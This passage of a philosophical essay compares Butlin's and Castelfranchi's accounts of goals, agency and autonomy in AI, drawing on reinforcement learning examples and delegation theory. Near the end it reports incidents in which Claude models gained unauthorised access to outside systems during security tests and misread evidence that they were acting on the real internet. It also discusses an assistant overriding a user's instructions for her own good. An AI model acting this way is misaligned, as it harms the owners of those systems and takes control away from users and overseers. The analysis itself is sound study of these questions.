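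He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that an agent learns to do things because they lead to situations where it can get more reward. AlexNet cannot learn this way because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

DQN can learn it by a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate in proportion to this error:

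error = *R* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

In an invented example, a system playing a game can go left, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or right, which earns nothing but leads to a corridor with a prize of 10 points at the end. All its estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it walks down the corridor and wins the prize, the error is 10, so its estimate for walking down the corridor rises to 5. The next time it goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for going right rises to 2.25. That is more than the 1 point it can get by going left, so it now favours going right, even though that move has never earned any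 points.

### Where the two criteria part

For Butlin, the player goes right because doing so leads to more reward, and this makes it an agent with a goal. In Castelfranchi's terms, this is a function, since going right persists because of its effect. The system stores the number 2.25 as the value of going right, but this number doesn't represent what lies in that direction.

Butlin would probably not dispute this, since he says his account of goals is not meant to describe having a goal in mind, or acting in a goal-directed way rather than from habit. The two authors therefore largely use the word "goal" for different things. Butlin wants to distinguish agents from everything else, and some of his agents act entirely from habit, while Castelfranchi wants to pick out one mechanism that an agent may have.

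Other systems that Butlin discusses show how much the criteria can differ. The verdicts in the table's last column apply Castelfranchi's definitions, but of these machines he assessed only the thermostat himself.

| System | An agent, according to Butlin? | Goal-directed, by Castelfranchi's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, because it has not learned | Yes, in the minimal cybernetic sense |
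| AlexNet | No, because its answers do not affect what comes next | No |
| DQN | Yes | Probably not, if it stores only the value of actions |
| Planner that receives a finished model of its world | No, because it has not learned | Yes, if a represented target guides its search |
| Copy of DQN trained on labelled examples of its moves | No, because its training took no account of consequences | It depends on the mechanism inside the copy |

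The last case is the hardest for Butlin, who denies that the copy is an agent even though it could play exactly as DQN does. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a human being, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first because it would have no history of learning. This is difficult to accept if the replica can already weigh its options and look for another way when one fails.

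Castelfranchi seems able to avoid that conclusion, because he looks at how an agent works now. But Paglieri and Castelfranchi define a goal as a representation with the function of steering behaviour, and Castelfranchi explains functions by their history. If "function" means the same in that definition, the replica would have no goals either. He would do better to define a goal only by what the representation currently does.

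Butlin objects that any account based on present mechanisms has trouble telling AlexNet and DQN apart, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. Castelfranchi could reply that he doesn't need to explain the difference by their goals. Both systems have functions, but DQN acquired its functions through the consequences of its actions.

### Looking for a goal in a trained system

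Reinforcement learning can produce more than habits. Butlin also describes R-Max, an algorithm that learns which situation follows each action and how much reward each situation offers, then chooses actions by looking several steps ahead. The devaluation test distinguishes R-Max from Q-learning, although neither Butlin nor Castelfranchi makes this comparison.

Suppose someone places each system directly at the end of the corridor, where it learns that the prize is now worth nothing. Back at the start, the Q-learning system still has its estimate of 2.25 for going right, so it goes right, like the heavily trained rats. It has to walk the route again before its estimates for the earlier steps can reflect the change. R-Max looks ahead, calculates that the corridor now leads to no reward, and goes left at once, like the rats with less training.

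R-Max meets most of Castelfranchi's requirements. It represents a result before acting, and changing the value of that result alone redirects its behaviour. It adds up rewards along possible paths instead of checking whether the world matches a target, so it does not quite follow the TOTE cycle. R-Max learned about its world, but a programmer gave it the procedure for looking ahead, so it shows that learning can supply the content of a goal, not that training alone can create the mechanism that uses one.

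The two criteria require different kinds of evidence when applied to language models. Butlin argued in 2022 that a model trained only to predict the next word, such as GPT-3, is not an agent, because its predictions during training do not affect the text it sees next. He thought a chatbot could become an agent if it predicted how users would respond, evaluated where the conversation might go and chose its words accordingly. By extension, a language model would meet his criterion if it were trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks in which each step changes what it faces next.

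Researchers would need to know more than how a model was trained to show that it has a goal in Castelfranchi's sense. They would have to find an encoding of the intended result inside the model and change it without changing the model's instructions or surroundings. If the model had such a goal, it would then choose different means to suit the new result and stop once that result was achieved.

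## What follows for the autonomy and predictability of AI systems?

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation, so the word means little without saying what the system is autonomous from and in what respect. Engineers often call a system autonomous if it runs without an operator, but such a system may be autonomous in only some respects. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may be autonomous from its owner in choosing a route but not in recharging, if the owner has to plug it in.

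In the later *Founding Autonomy* (2004), Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, a colleague at the National Research Council, treat autonomy as the opposite of dependence. An agent that lacks something it needs for a goal depends on whoever can provide it, and to that extent is not autonomous from them. Even this basic notion refers to goals, since a woman without a car depends on a driver only if she wants to go somewhere.

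### From stimuli, in means and in ends

An agent is autonomous from stimuli if its surroundings influence its actions without determining them. Castelfranchi calls explaining how this is possible the "Descartes problem". His solution relies on the TOTE cycle, in which a stimulus leads to action only if a goal is unmet. In the 2011 talk, he added that "unreality" regulates such an agent, meaning that it acts because of something that does not exist yet.

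Executive autonomy is the freedom to choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set. An agent that represents the goal can use it as a constant standard for judging different means, as the driver with failed brakes did.

Goal autonomy is having goals of one's own and taking on others' goals only for one's own reasons. In 2011 Castelfranchi called it the true form of autonomy. Omicini (2018), in *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, a set of lecture slides, lists the conditions that the 1995 paper sets for an agent to be fully autonomous from others:

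- It has goals that do not derive from another agent's will.
- It can decide between conflicting goals.
- It can take on other agents' goals, but only by choice and only as a way of achieving some goal of its own.
- Others can change its goals only by changing its beliefs.
- Nobody can change its beliefs automatically.

The last two conditions form what Castelfranchi calls a "double filter". If a man wants his colleague to take the early train, he can't put that goal directly into her mind, but he can tell her that the late train is cancelled. She then judges whether to believe him, and whether the news gives her a reason to leave early. He could pay her to act as if the late train were cancelled, but not to believe it. Castelfranchi calls this the "Pascal law".

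Omicini denies that an autonomous agent needs a goal. He thinks it needs only to contain its own control and some criterion for exercising it, and a goal is one possible criterion. Castelfranchi came close to conceding this for the lowest level of autonomy. In 2011 he denied "real" autonomy to agents that only respond to stimuli, but in 2012 he wrote that an agent autonomous from its physical environment must be at least goal-oriented, which does not require it to represent a goal. Executive autonomy may not require a represented goal either. DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, found its own ways to score although it probably represents no goal. Only goal autonomy plainly requires represented goals, because an agent without them has nothing to weigh another agent's goal against.

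### The missing motives of general AI

That remark about goal-oriented agents comes from *Autonomy for AGI* (Castelfranchi, 2012), a short commentary on Thórisson and Helgasson's review of designs for artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle many kinds of task). They defined autonomous systems as ones that perform tasks automatically and learn to do better at their "high-level goals". Castelfranchi welcomed their attention to autonomy, learning and the management of limited resources, but he found their analysis of autonomy weak and thought they had neglected motivation.

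Castelfranchi used resources as his example. Suppose a rover on Mars has enough power left to drill a rock or photograph a valley, but not both. The shortage forces it to choose between two goals, and a theory of managing power doesn't explain why it should prefer one of them. Thórisson and Helgasson did mention goals, so his complaint is really that they took them as given. His commentary doesn't fill this gap, and mostly refers readers to the 1990s debate on autonomous agents.

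The commentary also describes "autonomy in believing", which matters for AI. An agent has this autonomy if it draws on independent sources, bases its beliefs on evidence and can resist false information. Since an agent's beliefs determine which goals it pursues, someone who controls all its information can steer it without directly changing its goals.

### Taking on another agent's goal

An agent with goals of its own can still work for someone else. Castelfranchi explains this by goal adoption, which he defined in the 2011 talk:

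GOAL-ADOPT(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-GOAL(*x*, *p*, BEL(*x*, GOAL(*y*, *p*)))

In words, *x* adopts *y*'s goal *p* if *x* has the goal *p* because, and only as long as, *x* believes that *y* has it. The R stands for "relativised", meaning that the goal depends on the belief. A travel agent who wants Anna to reach Naples on Friday will drop that goal if the agent learns that she no longer wants to go.

Castelfranchi distinguishes three motives for adopting another agent's goal. In an exchange, each side serves the other for its own benefit, like the butcher and the brewer in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. In cooperation, two agents need each other for the same goal, so cheating would defeat the cheater's own purpose. Altruistic adoption, which he thinks is rare, serves no further personal advantage, so an autonomous agent need not be selfish.

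This seems to conflict with the 1995 condition that an autonomous agent adopts goals only to achieve its own. Castelfranchi called such an agent "self-interested", and did so again in 2012. The conflict disappears if an agent's own goals can be about other people. For example, a father may drive his daughter to the station because he wants her to be happy, and that goal is his own even though it is about her. On this reading, "self-interested" is a misleading word for an agent that acts on its own motives, whatever they are.

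### Whose goals are they?

Designers and training supply an AI system's goals, so it is not obvious that any of them could be its own. But people did not create all their goals either. In 2011 Castelfranchi listed four origins:

- **Given:** evolution provides the goal, a designer builds in a fixed set of motives, or someone writes a goal in from outside.
- **Learned:** the agent acquires the goal through imitation, accident, or pleasure and pain, or comes to value a means as an end.
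- **Adopted:** the agent takes the goal on through an order, a norm, a request or an exchange.
- **Discovered:** the agent works out by reasoning that the goal is a means to another one.

Here a machine's built-in motives are grouped with an animal's inherited ones. The 1995 conditions, in Omicini's summary, are stricter. They exclude goals that derive from another agent's will, which rules out motives built in by a designer but not those inherited through evolution, since evolution has no will. Taken literally, this would also exclude a woman's honesty if her parents deliberately taught it to her. It seems better to ask how a goal works now. A goal could count as the agent's own if the agent uses it to judge other goals and others can change it only through the agent's beliefs. This proposal keeps most of Castelfranchi's conditions but drops the one about a goal's origin, which Castelfranchi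 himself did not drop.

Because the proposal treats autonomy as a relation, a present-day AI assistant could have some goal autonomy from its user but much less from its developer. Suppose training has given the assistant a lasting goal of helping its users, though whether a particular model has such a goal depends on what is inside it. When a user asks for a train ticket, the assistant adopts her goal because doing so serves its own, and it could refuse if the request conflicted with another of its goals. The developer, however, can change the assistant's goals by retraining it, without giving it any reason to change them.

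Developers routinely retrain their models, which can change the models' goals directly. Someone might object that a brain surgeon could change a person's goals just as directly, and that this possibility doesn't make the person less autonomous. But surgeons hardly ever do this. The difference is one of degree, and it would shrink if a developer stopped retraining a model.

### What an observer has to know

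If goals and beliefs regulate what an agent does, they also affect how well others can predict it. The contrast can be written like this:

reactive agent: action = *f*(input)

goal-directed agent: action = *f*(input, beliefs, goals)

Someone who knows a reactive agent's rules can predict its actions from its present input alone. A goal-directed agent can respond to the same input in different ways, depending on its goals. For example, if two passengers hear that the train to Naples is cancelled, one who has to be there by noon may run for the coach, while one who was going only out of duty may go home.

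This contrast is a reconstruction from Castelfranchi's theory, but his work with Falcone contains parts of it. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) analyses delegation, in which one agent (the client) relies on another (the contractor) to achieve a goal. In the simplest case, the contractor doesn't know that anyone is relying on it. The client must believe that the contractor will do the task in time and, if the contractor is a cognitive agent, that it intends to.

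They also said explicitly that autonomy makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict. They wrote that the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less passively "obedient" it is, and the more likely it is to do something the client didn't expect. This warning applies even to an agent that wants only to help, because they deliberately left out conflicts that arise from an agent having its own goals. Goal autonomy should add to the uncertainty, but that is an inference from their theory.

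Another inference is that the results of a goal-directed agent's behaviour are easier to predict than its individual actions. Anyone who knows that the first passenger has to be in Naples can predict that she will probably get there, but not whether she will take a coach, a taxi or a later train. With a reactive agent, an observer can predict each response but may not know where a series of responses will lead in unfamiliar surroundings.

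Clients often can't avoid this uncertainty by giving more exact instructions. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish closed delegation, where the client specifies every action, from open delegation, where the client specifies only a result or leaves part of the plan to the contractor. They argue that open delegation is often necessary because the contractor will have local, up-to-date knowledge that the client lacks.

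*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which draws on their analysis, adds that a current AI agent's memory and skills may change after someone has delegated a task to it, so a prediction based on what it was like at the start can go out of date.

### Booking a trip

Falcone and Castelfranchi classify help by how far the contractor departs from the request. In an invented example, a woman in Rome has to give a talk in Naples at noon on Friday. She tells her AI assistant to book the eight o'clock train, which a strike may cancel.

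| Level of help | What the assistant does | What she gains | What she may not foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Books the eight o'clock train | Exactly what she asked for | Nothing about the booking, though the strike may strand her |
| Overhelp | Books that train and a return ticket | One task fewer | The extra cost |
| Critical help | Books a coach that arrives at eleven | She reaches her talk despite the strike | How and when she will travel |
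| Critical overhelp | Books the coach and a return ticket | She reaches her talk and has one task fewer | The cost, and how and when she will travel |
| Hyper-critical help | Books nothing, because she is ill, and arranges for her to speak by video | Protection of her health, which she had not considered | Whether she will travel at all |

She can predict literal help from her request alone. To predict critical help, she also has to know what the assistant believes about the strike and why it thinks she wants the train. If it thinks she chose the train to work on the way, it may look for another train instead of a coach. Hyper-critical help depends on what the assistant thinks her interests are and whether it ranks them above her instructions.

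Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most conflicts over such help to end quickly, because the contractor means well and the client usually welcomes initiative. But serious conflicts can arise when the assistant duplicates something the client has already arranged, such as a lift home, when the client thinks the new plan won't work, or when the assistant exceeds its role. They think this last problem is a particular concern in organisations. They define a contractor as entitled to take a step when both sides know that the client is committed not to oppose it or be "astonished" by it. An assistant can therefore surprise its user about the details without exceeding its role, as long as the user has agreed to that kind of surprise.

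The assistant can also propose the coach and wait for an answer. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, list the freedom to reopen negotiation as one of the factors that determine a contractor's autonomy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise recommends that AI agents challenge a request, or ask a human to verify it, when it seems safe but is ambiguous in context. Asking makes the assistant easier to predict but takes the user's time, and an assistant that asked about everything would save her little work.

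How often an AI system should ask its user depends partly on how well it understands them. *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy* (Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) describes a robot designed to learn how far to rely on its own model of the user. The experiment was meant to show that such a robot can keep users satisfied even as it becomes worse at understanding them. But users can be satisfied with what a robot does without having predicted it.

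### In whose interest?

According to a student's notes on the lecture *For a Science-oriented AI & not servant of the business*, Castelfranchi demands that artificial agents explain their reasons and motives, which requires a cognitive model of both. This demand fits the account of prediction above. If the assistant tells the woman that it chose the coach because of the strike and her noon talk, she can guess what it will do the next time a train is doubtful, which a printout of its code would hardly help her do.

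In the notes, Castelfranchi also asked whose interests agents serve. He defined a person's interests as what is better for her and her goals, whether or not she understands or pursues it. Parents and teachers have what he called a "tutelary" role, because they look after someone's interests even against her present wishes. The assistant that cancels the trip takes on such a role. Castelfranchi pointed out that agents deciding "for us" can mean in our place or for our good, and he asked whether a recommender system serves the user or the seller. A seller could use the same knowledge of the woman's habits to sell her a more expensive ticket and present this as help.

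According to the notes, Castelfranchi also said in passing that social robots and intelligent agents will not govern in their own interest. The notes include the remark "science fiction!" in brackets but no argument for his claim. They do record that he asked whether people are losing control of autonomous agents and of the uses others may make of them.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The company found recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to complete their task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task. So the incidents are not examples of AI acting in its own interest, and to that extent they are consistent with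 what Castelfranchi said.

Castelfranchi did not apply his terms to these cases, but in those terms the recklessness seems to involve too little exercise of one part of goal autonomy. Other people set the goal, and the models had wide executive autonomy, which they used to choose harmful means. Choosing means well requires weighing them against other goals, such as not harming outsiders. The 1995 conditions place that weighing under goal autonomy, since a fully autonomous agent decides between conflicting goals and takes on a task only by choice. Alternatively, the models may have weighed the harm but given it too little importance. In that case, more goal autonomy would have helped only if their other goals had been good.

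Anthropic's other main finding was biased reasoning. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were acting on the real internet. In Castelfranchi's double filter, an agent's beliefs determine which goals it pursues, but here the task seems to have shaped the beliefs. The finding also weakens his demand for explanations. One model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but clearer evidence to the contrary did not meaningfully change its behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Anyone relying on its stated reasons would have expected it to stop sooner. An agent's stated reasons and motives help predict its behaviour only if they actually regulate that behaviour.

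Asking whose interests an agent serves is not enough either, because an agent can do harm that is in nobody's interest by pursuing an assigned goal with too little regard for anything else. Neither Anthropic nor the owners of the affected systems wanted these actions, and the assessment found no separate aim of the models' own that the actions served.
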